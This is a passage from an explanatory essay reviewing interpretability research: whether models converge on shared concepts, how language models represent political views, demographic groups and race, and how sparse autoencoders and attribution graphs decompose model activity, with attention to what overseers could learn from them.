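Some researchers have looked for natural concepts by checking whether independently trained networks end up alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, even images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It argued that the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did.

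Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture and its caption, they found the picture's nearest neighbours according to the vision model and the caption's nearest neighbours according to the language model, then counted how many items appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for more skilled language models.

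Later work has narrowed this result. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways larger networks can look alike by chance. Wider networks use more numbers to represent each item, which raises some similarity scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks have more layers, so researchers who report the best-matching pair of layers have more chances to find a close match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, measured how much similarity remained, and corrected for it.

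One of the scores they tested, linear CKA, measures how closely two models agree about the similarities between all pairs of items. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that convergence is mainly local. They found that as models improve, they agree more about which items are close neighbours, but found little evidence that they agree more about the overall arrangement or about distances.

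Even the local agreement may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten nearest neighbours of an item in one vision model and one language model. The lists overlapped by 13.5 per cent in a collection of 1,024 items, but by only 0.8 per cent in one of 15 million. In a small collection, both models may share the same few cars as neighbours of a car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the neighbours can be cars in the same pose for the vision model and captions about the same make for the language model. Agreement between models trained on the same type of data persisted as the collection grew.

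The dispute continues. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) links all the items into one network with the shortest possible total link length. It reports that better models increasingly agree on which items are linked, and presents this as evidence of convergence beyond local neighbourhoods. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that about 88 per cent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure is mostly local. But they also showed that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a global trend when applied to the best-matching layers, and they regard global convergence as an open question.

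All these tests used pictures or videos and the text that goes with them, so they offer little direct evidence about concepts of class, trust or authority. They also compare models with other models, and as Pierucci and colleagues point out, networks with similar designs and overlapping training data could learn the same distinction without any human having a concept for it. Shared neighbours don't show that two models use the same concept. If one model arranged voters by age and another by home ownership, a voter would often have the same neighbours in both, because older people are more likely to own their homes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that similar internal structures don't establish what the structures represent.

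Measuring whether networks agree with people requires data from people. Huh and colleagues cite studies that found similarities between networks and brain activity, which they think may arise because both face similar tasks and data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats this similarity as a separate prediction, which follows from the hypothesis only if brains share the same representation of reality. Even a match with brain activity wouldn't mean that people had a concept they could use in an argument, just as people recognise faces very accurately although most can't explain how.

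### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects advanced AI to be catastrophic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traces much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to whether AI would use concepts that humans lack. He calls this a *delta*, meaning a small difference in belief that explains many larger ones. His best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI to use concepts fundamentally alien to humans, at least where it matters.

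Wentworth argues that if Yudkowsky is right, nobody could reliably give a powerful AI an instruction in the sense they intended, because nothing in its ontology would correspond to what their words meant. However good the tools became, interpretability would provide only rough correlations that failed in new situations. Wentworth says that a 99 per cent probability of doom would then be reasonable. If the hypothesis holds instead, most human concepts have a faithful translation of manageable length, and the technical approaches to alignment become possible again. He puts the probability that Yudkowsky is right at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

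A reply under the post that appears to be by Yudkowsky takes a less absolute view. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI, since electrons are part of the natural world that both AIs and humans have to predict. He expects concepts to do with action to diverge more, and *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, to diverge most. One of his examples is "easy to understand", since different minds find different things easy and an AI might have no notion of effort at all. He also considers human values heavily reflective.

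A model of society, though, is partly a model of human minds. A network that predicts which tax forms people will fill in wrongly has to track what people find easy, whether or not anything is easy for the network. Another commenter argued that predicting any system that depends heavily on human behaviour means predicting what people want, so an efficient model of it should represent human values fairly explicitly. The commenter added that this would give researchers a representation of human values to find, but wouldn't make the AI share those values.

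### Concepts that society is made of

The case that an AI would use familiar concepts is stronger for society than for physics. Electrons behave the same way whatever people think about them, but money, marriage and public office exist partly because people have the concepts. The philosopher John Searle argued in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) that facts like these take the form "X counts as Y in context C". Printed paper, for example, counts as money in a country because people there accept it as money.

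In November 2016 the Indian government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. The notes were physically unchanged, but people queued at banks to get rid of them. To predict the queues, a model would have to track what people counted as money as well as the physical notes, so it would need some version of their concept of money.

Ian Hacking, another philosopher, added that people respond to the categories others put them in. On his account, patients diagnosed with multiple personality learned what the diagnosis involved and came to fit it more closely, which changed what psychiatrists expected to see. He called this a looping effect. To stay accurate, a model would have to track such categories as they changed, and one that had stopped training would gradually become outdated.

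This is a good argument, but it shows only that an accurate model must carry information about the categories people act on. The model needn't store each category as a single feature. It might represent money through hundreds of special cases, such as wages, bribes and pocket money, and researchers would have to piece the concept together from them. It might also have several versions of a concept where an overseer has one. A commenter on Wentworth's post notes that after a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may say a couple were never married while other people say they were. A model that predicts both the priest and the tax office needs both meanings, and people can understand each.

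The argument also applies only where a concept affects the behaviour being predicted. A model of how crowds leave a stadium may predict well from just walking speeds and exit widths.

### Regularities nobody has in mind

People's own concepts don't cover everything that happens in a society, because their actions combine into results nobody intended. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The northern route begins with its narrow road, and the southern route ends with its own. The drivers divide evenly, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

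The council then builds a very fast link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. A driver can now use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a wide one, so everyone uses both narrow roads. The new link has therefore lengthened everyone's journey by 15 minutes, to 80 minutes, and no driver can shorten it by changing route alone.

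This effect is named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who described it in 1968. Drivers can produce it without having the concept, because they only need to know about roads, queues and being late. A model could therefore represent every concept the drivers have and still need something more to predict the traffic. Searle's argument doesn't guarantee that this will be something familiar.

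In this case the additional part is easy to learn once someone has explained it, and the same is true of many other ideas that social scientists developed to describe unintended effects. But these examples don't show that a model's discoveries would be just as teachable, because they are a biased sample. Textbooks leave out any social regularity that people never managed to understand, so we can't tell from them how many there are.

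Searle's argument also assumes that the participants are people. Pierucci and colleagues review experiments in which AI agents learned to communicate while working on shared tasks. In one, the agents developed a code that worked almost perfectly but was hard for people to interpret. In another, agents that began with human language drifted away from it once their training rewarded success at the task. If such agents came to do much of the buying, selling and negotiating in an economy, a model of that economy would have to track their conventions, which might not be built from human concepts. This is speculative, since the experiments took place in small artificial settings.

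### Researchers find what they look for

Interpretability research has so far found mostly familiar concepts in language models, such as places, sentiment and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues argue that its methods would produce this result whether or not models also contained unfamiliar ones. To train a probe, researchers need examples labelled with the property they want to find. Another common method compares a model's activity on two sets of texts chosen to differ in a known way. Some methods divide up a model's activity without labels, but researchers usually judge these by whether people can name the pieces. Pierucci and colleagues compare the situation to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found aliens in such a large universe, and suggest that the explanation may be where people have searched.

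The criticism is fair. Finding familiar concepts shows that H is large but gives little evidence about the size of X. The model may also not use some of the familiar concepts that researchers find. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and others in which components of a network matched recognisable features of the input but had little effect on what the network computed.

But a biased search isn't evidence that xeno-representations exist, and the training data also helps explain why so much looks familiar. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that language models learn mainly from text written by people, so human categories are among the strongest patterns in their training data. A model of society trained on news reports and official statistics would learn from data that people had already sorted into crimes, jobs and households. Phone locations and card payments are much less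 sorted, so a model trained on them would be a better place to look for unfamiliar concepts.

A fairer search would start from the model instead of a list of human concepts. Researchers could divide the model's activity into pieces without labeling them, draw a random sample, and keep those that change its forecasts when altered. They could then count how many of the remaining pieces people can describe well enough to predict when each will be active. The share that nobody could describe would be a rough upper estimate of how much of the sample was xeno, since some failures would come from poor tools or from analysts who gave up too soon.

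## What has been found about society inside language models?

Experiments on social knowledge inside language models mostly look for familiar categories such as party, age and race. They can show whether a model contains information about these categories, where that information is located, and whether the model uses it to answer questions. Because of this focus, they can't settle whether models also use concepts that humans lack.

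### Political views as a direction

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for the difference between liberal and conservative viewpoints in American politics inside three open models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing *attention heads*, small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Kim and colleagues trained probes to predict a politician's DW-NOMINATE score from the activations of these heads. The score, which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress, places each member on a scale from liberal to conservative.

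The probes were linear, so each one multiplied every activation by a fixed number and added up the results. The activations can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each activation, and a linear probe measures how far that point lies along one direction. Kim and colleagues found such directions for political perspective, and similar perspectives lay closer together. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) notes that these directions predict the slant of news media as well as lawmakers' votes. A probe that had only picked up facts about individual politicians would be unlikely to predict both.

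A direction that predicts votes in Congress may still have no effect on how the model answers a political question. Zhang writes in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* that it remains unclear how such representations contribute to a model's decisions.

Searches of this kind can also succeed by luck. Asghari and Nenno (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, looked for two ideas of the family, the "strict father" and the "nurturing parent", which are thought to shape people's politics. They found single dimensions of a model's activity that correlated strongly with each idea. But they had thousands of dimensions to choose from and only 117 texts for this test, a fifth of which they held back to check the result, so a few strong matches could be chance.

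### Reading a group's opinions

In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (ICLR 2026), Jahanparast, Hong and Chang went beyond a simple left-right scale and tried to read from a model how each of 22 demographic groups answers survey questions on many topics. They gave a model a group and a question, then trained probes to predict from its activations what share of the group chose each answer. The probes matched the real answers 52 to 66 per cent better than the model's own outputs did. Retraining the model on survey data gave similar results but took nearly 300 times as much computation.

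The information appeared quickly in the middle layers. Jahanparast and colleagues traced the gap between probe and output to the model's last step, which converts activations into a probability for each possible next word. According to a summary of *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* on the website Papernotes, they tested this by retraining only that step. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, this cut the error by 62 per cent on questions with two answers and by 46 per cent on those with three, which closed nearly the whole gap.

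The model may contain more information about public opinion than its answers show. But the probe's training included real survey results, so it could have learned what such results usually look like, for example that 95 per cent of a group rarely agree on anything. This may explain part of its lead over the model's answers.

Jahanparast and colleagues also intervened in the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a decomposition method, to find features that were active for particular groups, and changing these features moved the model's answers toward or away from those groups. According to the Papernotes summary, they multiplied the features by between 5 and 25. The experiment therefore shows that the features can influence answers when strongly amplified, but not how much they influence answers at their normal strength.

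### Forecasting votes from internal activity

In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's internal activity predicts elections better than its answers do. They used seven open models and surveys from six national elections, and varied the voters' attributes and the prompt wording to produce over 24 million combinations.

Their method depends on how neurons contribute to a layer's output. Each neuron has a fixed list of numbers, v, that it adds to the model's running calculation, and its activation, m, sets how strongly it does so:

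contribution of a layer's neurons = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Ball and colleagues trained a probe for each party on its published positions, taken from voting-advice websites such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. They then picked out neurons whose output vectors pointed unusually strongly along the probe's direction or against it. To check that a neuron mattered, they reversed its contribution and kept the neuron only if this made the party's name less likely. They then gave the model descriptions of voters, recorded how active each party's neurons were, and converted the totals into vote shares.

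These shares were often closer to the survey results than the model's stated probabilities were. The improvement varied by country, party and model. In many countries it was more reliable for voters described by age, education or employment than for voters described by their opinions. Ball and colleagues call the method forecasting, but four of the six elections took place between 2019 and 2021, before the developers trained these models, so the results may have been in the training data.

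Neruda and colleagues faced the same difficulty because they studied only the models' outputs. They described 3,880 Czech survey respondents to four OpenAI models, using ten variables such as age, region and income, and asked how each person had voted in 2021. The models' answers, added up, came close to the official result. To find out what the models would produce without the descriptions, the researchers also asked directly for the election result, and separately for the vote of an unspecified Czech resident. These comparisons help, but outputs can't show whether a model connected a person's circumstances to a party or started from a remembered result and adjusted it.

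### Comparing two maps

Jahanparast and colleagues scored each group's answers separately. But to forecast how society will react, a model also needs to capture how groups relate to one another, for example that older Democrats are closer to young Democrats than to Republicans of their own age. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tested whether a model arranges groups by how similar their opinions are. It is a preprint by one independent author, but its methods are unusually careful.

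Suppose a survey asks three groups whether they agree with a statement, are neutral or disagree. Young Democrats split 60, 20 and 20 per cent, older Democrats 50, 20 and 30, and older Republicans 20, 20 and 60. The distance between two groups is the least movement that would turn one set of answers into the other. For young and older Democrats, 10 per cent of people would have to move two places, from "agree" to "disagree", so the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The table compares these distances with invented ones from two attention heads.

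| Pair of groups | Distance in survey | Distance in head P | Distance in head Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young Democrats and older Democrats | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Older Democrats and older Republicans | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Young Democrats and older Republicans | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances. Head P puts the pairs in the same order as the survey, so its correlation is 1. Head Q swaps the two closest pairs, which lowers its correlation to 0.5.

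Robbani did this for 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The survey distance between each pair of groups was an average over up to 300 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Robbani gave Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, short descriptions of each group in four wordings and recorded its activations at 1,089 places, including all 1,024 attention heads. Robbani compared groups only within six sets, such as the groups defined by age and party, and each set contained between 153 and 528 pairs.

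When many heads are compared, the best one will match fairly well by chance. When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best head still reached a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 in the top 5 per cent of shuffles, depending on the set. To address this, Robbani chose a head using part of the data and scored it on the rest. One version used three wordings to choose the head and the fourth to test it, while the other used half the groups to choose it and the remaining half to test it.

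| Attributes that define the groups | Best head, uncorrected | Corrected range |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 |

The model's arrangement was fairly accurate for age, education and party, but poor for race combined with religion. The results for race and religion also depended on phrasing. The best head scored 0.45 with one wording and 0.16 with another. Noise in the survey doesn't explain this, because the distances in random halves of the survey data matched almost perfectly.

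Barenholtz had shown that word associations alone can produce much of what looks like an inner map, and Robbani checked for this too. Robbani used a small text-comparison model to measure how similar the group labels were as phrases, then removed that similarity from the results. Head 16 in layer 11 had matched the survey in all six sets. After the correction, its correlation with the survey was still 0.35 to 0.59 in five of them. For education and income, it fell from 0.67 to 0.35, probably because phrases for neighbouring income brackets resemble each other. For race and religion, the remaining correlation was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

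Robbani had noticed this head because it kept appearing among the best, so choosing it was not an independent prediction. A different model, Qwen3-8B, had a similar head in another layer, and race and religion came last there too.

### A good map that barely affects the answers

Robbani next tested whether Mistral-7B uses this arrangement when it answers survey questions. The simplest test was to replace the whole identity in the prompt, so that a question put to a member of group A became the same question put to a member of group B. If the model uses identity well, its prediction should then move toward B's real answers. The gain is:

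gain = distance(prediction for A, real answers of B) − distance(prediction for B, real answers of B)

The average gain was about 0.004, while the prediction's total distance from the real answers was about 0.37. Swapping the identity moved the prediction by less than 2 per cent of its error, and by only 3.9 per cent in a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions. On one question, the real gap between people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 was 11 percentage points, but the model's answer moved by only 1.7 points. Robbani read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters, which may differ from what a model would write in its own words.

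Changing the prompt affects everything at once, so Robbani used a narrower intervention called *patching*, which copies activations from the model's run on one group's prompt into its run on another's. Patching only head 16, which had the best general map, never reliably moved the answers in the right direction. For race and religion, it moved them in the wrong direction compared with patching random heads in all 12 pairs of groups tested.

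Patching all 32 heads in layer 11 together worked better, with a clear effect for groups defined by race and ideology (p = 0.002), although their map was among the worst. The same patch had no clear effect for groups defined by education and income, whose map was among the best. Six sets of groups are too few to estimate how a map's accuracy relates to its use. But the contrast does show that a model can have an accurate map without using it, unless the model stores the same information in several layers, in which case changing one layer at a time would miss the effect. Robbani ran the patching experiments only on Mistral-7B.

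A third test measured how useful the map would be to someone who read it directly. A probe on head 16 predicted groups' answers 21 to 31 per cent more accurately than the model's own answers did. Jahanparast and colleagues reported a similar finding, but Robbani also compared the probe with a baseline that ignored which group was being asked about and used the average of the other groups' real answers to the same question. For groups defined by age and party, the baseline's error was 0.133, against 0.211 for the best probe. The probe had learned more about the questions than about the differences between groups.

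When Robbani ranked the groups by the probes' predicted answers to each question, the rankings had almost no correlation with the real ones. A map of the groups can still be good despite this, because its distances average over hundreds of questions and don't show which group is higher on any of them. For example, knowing that young Democrats and older Republicans are far apart doesn't tell us which group supports nuclear power more.

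### Readable, arranged and used

Robbani distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. Information is *readable* if a probe can extract it from a model's activations. It is *faithfully arranged* if the relations inside the model match those in the world. It is *used* if changing it changes the model's answers. The results from Mistral-7B suggest that having one of these properties doesn't guarantee the others.

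Suppose a researcher is checking a model's forecast that a pension reform will fail, and a probe finds an accurate representation of voters' ages inside the model. The forecast might depend on that representation, through a prediction that older voters will block the reform. Or it might come from an association between the words "pension reform" and news stories about protests, with the age information playing no part. The probe result is a good reason to investigate, but to learn which explanation is right, the researcher would have to change the age representation while the model makes this forecast and see whether the prediction changes.

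The evidence doesn't show that language models generally fail to use social information. Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, and a system that predicts group differences well would have to use some information about groups. The gap between Mistral-7B's good internal map and its poor answers may be partly because the model isn't very good at the task.

### Race and ethnicity as scattered clues

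Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, studied a case where using social information does harm, namely how Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B represent race and ethnicity. They used toxic statements about minority groups and sentences from hospital notes. They trained probes to recognise each group, then searched the last four layers for neurons aligned with the probes and listed the words each neuron makes more likely.

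No single neuron stood for a race. One neuron in Llama promoted Chinese surnames such as Li and Wang, and another promoted Chinese place names. Neurons that the search linked to Native Americans promoted words such as "colonial" in all three models.

The hospital notes sometimes stated a patient's race and sometimes gave only a clue, such as a need for an interpreter. When Hu and colleagues trained probes on the clues alone, the direction for White patients was associated with words about Russia and Eastern Europe, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in these records. Labelling that direction "White" would be accurate for this dataset but badly wrong elsewhere.

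Hu and colleagues then asked the models to guess patients' race from the clues. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Mistral made 21 mistakes in all, and Qwen made 36. Reversing the neurons for the wrong label at five times their usual strength corrected about 80 per cent of the errors in Llama, 75 per cent in Mistral and all of them in Qwen. When the strength was raised to 20 times the usual level, Qwen answered "unknown" in 63 per cent of cases.

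A neuron's activity was a poor guide to its influence. In Llama, the neurons that responded to indirect clues about Asian patients were more active than those that responded to explicit labels, but changing them had less effect. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network carry the same clues and make up for the change.

Correcting Llama's errors by reversing neurons doesn't reveal why it mistook White patients for Asian ones. In the last few layers, a neuron that promotes the word "Asian" will affect whether the model writes "Asian", whatever led the model to that answer. Hu and colleagues also kept only neurons whose words clearly matched the group, so they didn't test any unreadable neurons that contributed to the errors.

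### "Us" and "them" in changing places

Finding where a model processes a piece of social information is more useful if that location is stable. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location is stable for a common bias, in which models continue sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them". They used 660 prompts and four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3 8B, and compared the probabilities of happy and unhappy words at the end of each prompt. They studied *edges*, the connections along which one component passes information to another, rather than neurons, and estimated how much each edge contributed to the bias.

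They conclude that the bias is concentrated in a small share of the edges, mostly in the middle and late layers. The evidence is mixed. Removing the top 5 per cent of edges eliminated most of the estimated contribution, but keeping only the top 30 edges gave a bias score that differed from the full model's by 61 to 86 per cent. Replacing the activity on the top 1 per cent of edges reduced the measured bias by 3 per cent in GPT-2 Small and 36 per cent in Llama-3, compared with 2 and 10 per cent for randomly chosen edges. These edges matter more than others, but much of the bias evidently survives without them.

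The important edges also changed when Prama and colleagues trained the models further. After training on the works of Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92 per cent of its top 300 edges for positivity about "us", and Llama-2 kept 2 per cent. Training meant to reduce the bias left Llama-3 with none of its original top edges for "us", although it kept 84 per cent of those for the two conditions combined. Some of this change may be noise, because the method uses an approximate score to pick 300 edges from more than 540,000 candidates. But if the effect is real, a map of a model's social knowledge could go out of date whenever the developer updates the model, even if the update has nothing to do with society.

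Prama and colleagues also found that the bias was entangled with ordinary language ability. Disrupting the important edges made the models worse at judging grammar, choosing sensible endings and predicting text. Disrupting random edges also did damage, so some of the harm comes from the crude method. Still, they could not remove the bias without harming the models' other abilities, which suggests that the models' treatment of "us" and "them" is not a separate part that could be studied or repaired alone.

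### What nobody has tested

Most of these experiments used open models with between 7 and 14 billion weights, and some used much smaller ones. The leading commercial systems are far more capable, but outsiders can't inspect their weights. Neruda and colleagues, for example, could only query OpenAI's models. A larger model might represent society more precisely and rely on that representation more, but it might also spread the same knowledge over more components, which would make it harder to trace.

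The evidence is also mostly American. The most detailed work on groups used data from Pew's American surveys, though Ball and colleagues covered six countries and Nourji (2026) has begun to look for left–right ideology in representations of the European Parliament.

A more serious gap is that all of this work concerns fixed differences, such as how Democrats and Republicans answer a question or which words go with an ethnic group. A fuller model of society would also have to represent change, such as how opinion shifts after a scandal or how depositors react when they see others withdrawing their money. Researchers could start with groups whose views shifted between two surveys, tell a model what happened in between, and check whether its representations of the groups change as the opinions did. They could then intervene on those representations to see whether the model's forecasts depend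 on the change.

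## Can a large model be taken apart into readable pieces?

The experiments on party, age and race each started with a category that people already use and searched for it inside a model. In decomposition, researchers instead divide a model's activity into pieces without choosing in advance what to look for, then try to work out what each piece tracks and how the pieces combine. If this worked well enough, an overseer could see which considerations went into a forecast, including ones nobody had thought to search for.

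### More features than dimensions

Many neurons in a large model respond to several unrelated things, so single neurons often don't work as readable pieces. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

Suppose a layer has only two activations but has to represent three topics: strikes, elections and floods. The layer's state is a point on a flat sheet, and each topic can have its own arrow from the centre, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. Strikes get (1, 0), elections (−0.5, 0.87) and floods (−0.5, −0.87). Later layers can read a topic's strength by multiplying the matching coordinates of the point and the topic's arrow, then adding the results. A passage about a strike puts the point at (1, 0), which gives a reading of 1 for strikes and −0.5 for each of the others. Treating negative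 readings as zero removes this interference.

A passage about both strikes and elections moves the point to (0.5, 0.87), and each topic now reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three topics are present, the arrows cancel and the point lands at (0, 0), as it would if none were present. The packing works only when few topics occur together. That is usually true of language, since any one passage touches on a tiny share of what a model has learned about.

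Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Bal (2026) explains in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* that the number of directions that barely interfere with one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer may therefore hold far more features than it has neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo this packing. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives it in two lines:

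z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations at one layer. The *encoder* (the first line) turns it into a much longer list, z, with one entry for each feature. The function σ sets most of the entries to zero, which is why z is called a *sparse code*. The *decoder* (the second line) gives each feature a direction and adds up the directions of the active features, in proportion to their strengths, to produce x̂, a copy of the original activations. Training sets the numbers in W and b, usually by minimising something like this:

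loss = (squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many features. The researchers choose the number λ, which sets how much the second term counts. Suppose one code uses two features with strengths 2 and 1 and leaves an error of 0.5, while another adds two more features of strength 0.5 each and cuts the error to 0.2. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.8 and 0.6, so the longer code is better, but if λ is 0.5, they are 2.0 and 2.2, and the shorter code is better. Some newer autoencoders drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features.

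This loss does not reward meaning, but researchers hope that sparse pieces will also be readable, and the early results were encouraging. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that most features from GPT-2 small seemed interpretable and that deleting them typically had predictable effects. In GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, some features were active for the same concept in several languages. These were the researchers' own impressions of features they had looked through.

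Bal shows why the choice of exchange rate matters, using an artificial network whose true features were known. The network had to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, and it kept only the 22 most important. On average, fewer than two of the 32 were present at once. Autoencoders that used about 13 features at a time copied the activations almost perfectly but found only 11 per cent of the 22 true features. Autoencoders limited to 4 at a time had more than 30 times the error but found all 22. An autoencoder can therefore copy activations more accurately while finding fewer of the true features, and nobody knows how many features should be active at once in a real language model.

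### Features that track something and cause nothing

Even a feature with an obvious meaning may play no part in what the model does. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained very small language models on artificial languages, including one of arithmetic expressions. One feature was active exactly when the model needed one more expression to finish, so it looked like part of a counter. They held this feature at a large negative value, at zero and at a large positive value while the model completed four sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. The model wrote the right number every time. Changing a feature that was active only on adjectives also had essentially no visible effect on the sentences the model wrote.

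Other parts of the model's activity may have carried the same information, making the feature that Menon and colleagues changed unnecessary. In response, they added a term to the training loss that rewards features that affect the output. The new features often did influence the output, but the models were tiny and they call the result a proof of concept.

Bal found another way a feature can be misleading. When two things seldom occur together, a network may store them as opposite ends of one direction, so that, for example, a positive value means a strike and a negative value means a flood. An autoencoder feature along that line matches both equally well, because the standard matching score ignores the sign. But the encoder lets through only positive values, so the feature stays inactive for floods. In Bal's artificial network, 2 of the 22 features that passed the standard test in a good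 autoencoder were inactive when they should have been active, as were 17 of 22 in a poor one. Pushing some of these features in the negative direction still changed the output. An engineer could therefore use such a feature to make the model write about a flood, even though a monitor that relied on it would miss every flood.

The results for larger models are more favourable. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) took features that respond to a single word and deleted them at every layer of several models, covering 208 combinations of layer, model and autoencoder. In 178 of these, the deletions lowered the model's score for that word by more than chance would explain. But the effect was typically small. Only 13 per cent of the features for ordinary nouns moved the score by more than 0.1, compared with 58 per cent of those for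 numbers.

The result also depended on who had trained the autoencoder. With one family of autoencoders, the word recovered to within twice its original rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time, apparently because nearby features made up for the loss. It recovered less easily with two other families, and the difference remained when Cho and colleagues compared autoencoders on the same underlying model. So a finding that the model needs a particular feature depends partly on the autoencoder used. Interventions can also have different effects on different inputs, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites cases in which they had the opposite of the intended effect.

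Small choices in training can change the pieces as well. When Menon and colleagues replaced a model's activations with the autoencoder's copy, the share of the model's sentences that were grammatical ranged from 92 per cent to 0.4 per cent, depending only on how they had rescaled the numbers. Random starting values may matter too. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this instability among the method's known failures. If two teams decomposed the same model of society and only one found a feature for distrust of banks, an overseer would have no obvious way to decide between them. A sensible precaution would be to repeat the decomposition several times and rely mainly on the pieces that recur.

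### From features to a path

An autoencoder describes a model's activity at one layer. To explain a forecast, researchers also need to know how features in early layers lead to features in later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic describe a method for this in *Circuit Tracing*. Their tool, a *cross-layer transcoder*, has an encoder, a sparse code and a decoder, like an autoencoder. It reads the activations at one layer and predicts what the network's neurons will contribute at that layer and all later ones, rather than copying the activations. Its features can therefore replace the neurons, giving researchers a surrogate of the original model with more readable parts.

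For a given prompt, the researchers record which features are active and calculate how much each one contributes to each later one:

influence of feature s on feature t = (activity of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t)

The influences on a feature add up to its total input. Where the surrogate's numbers differ from the original model's, an *error node* adds the difference without explaining it. The method also takes as given the model's *attention patterns*, which determine which earlier words the model draws on at each position in the text. An *attribution graph* shows features as points and influences as arrows, running from the words of the prompt to the next word of the answer. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers delete the points and arrows that contribute little and group similar features by hand.

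Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one case, the prompt described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances".

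The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the graph contained a group of features for it. Features for the pregnancy contributed most to this group, followed by those for blood pressure. The pre-eclampsia features then contributed to features for other signs of the condition, including vision problems. A weaker branch led from the symptoms to disorders of the gall bladder and bile ducts. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in the original model. The model's most likely answer changed to a question about decreased appetite, a common symptom of the bile-duct disorders.

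An overseer of a social forecast would also want a named intermediate judgement and an experiment showing that the forecast depends on it. But this medical example was a textbook case with one obvious diagnosis. In another example, the model chose to ask a tired, breathless man about chest pain. That question would be a good way to distinguish two heart conditions, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared them.

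Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the software available for several open models, so researchers elsewhere can now draw such graphs too.

### How much do the pieces capture?

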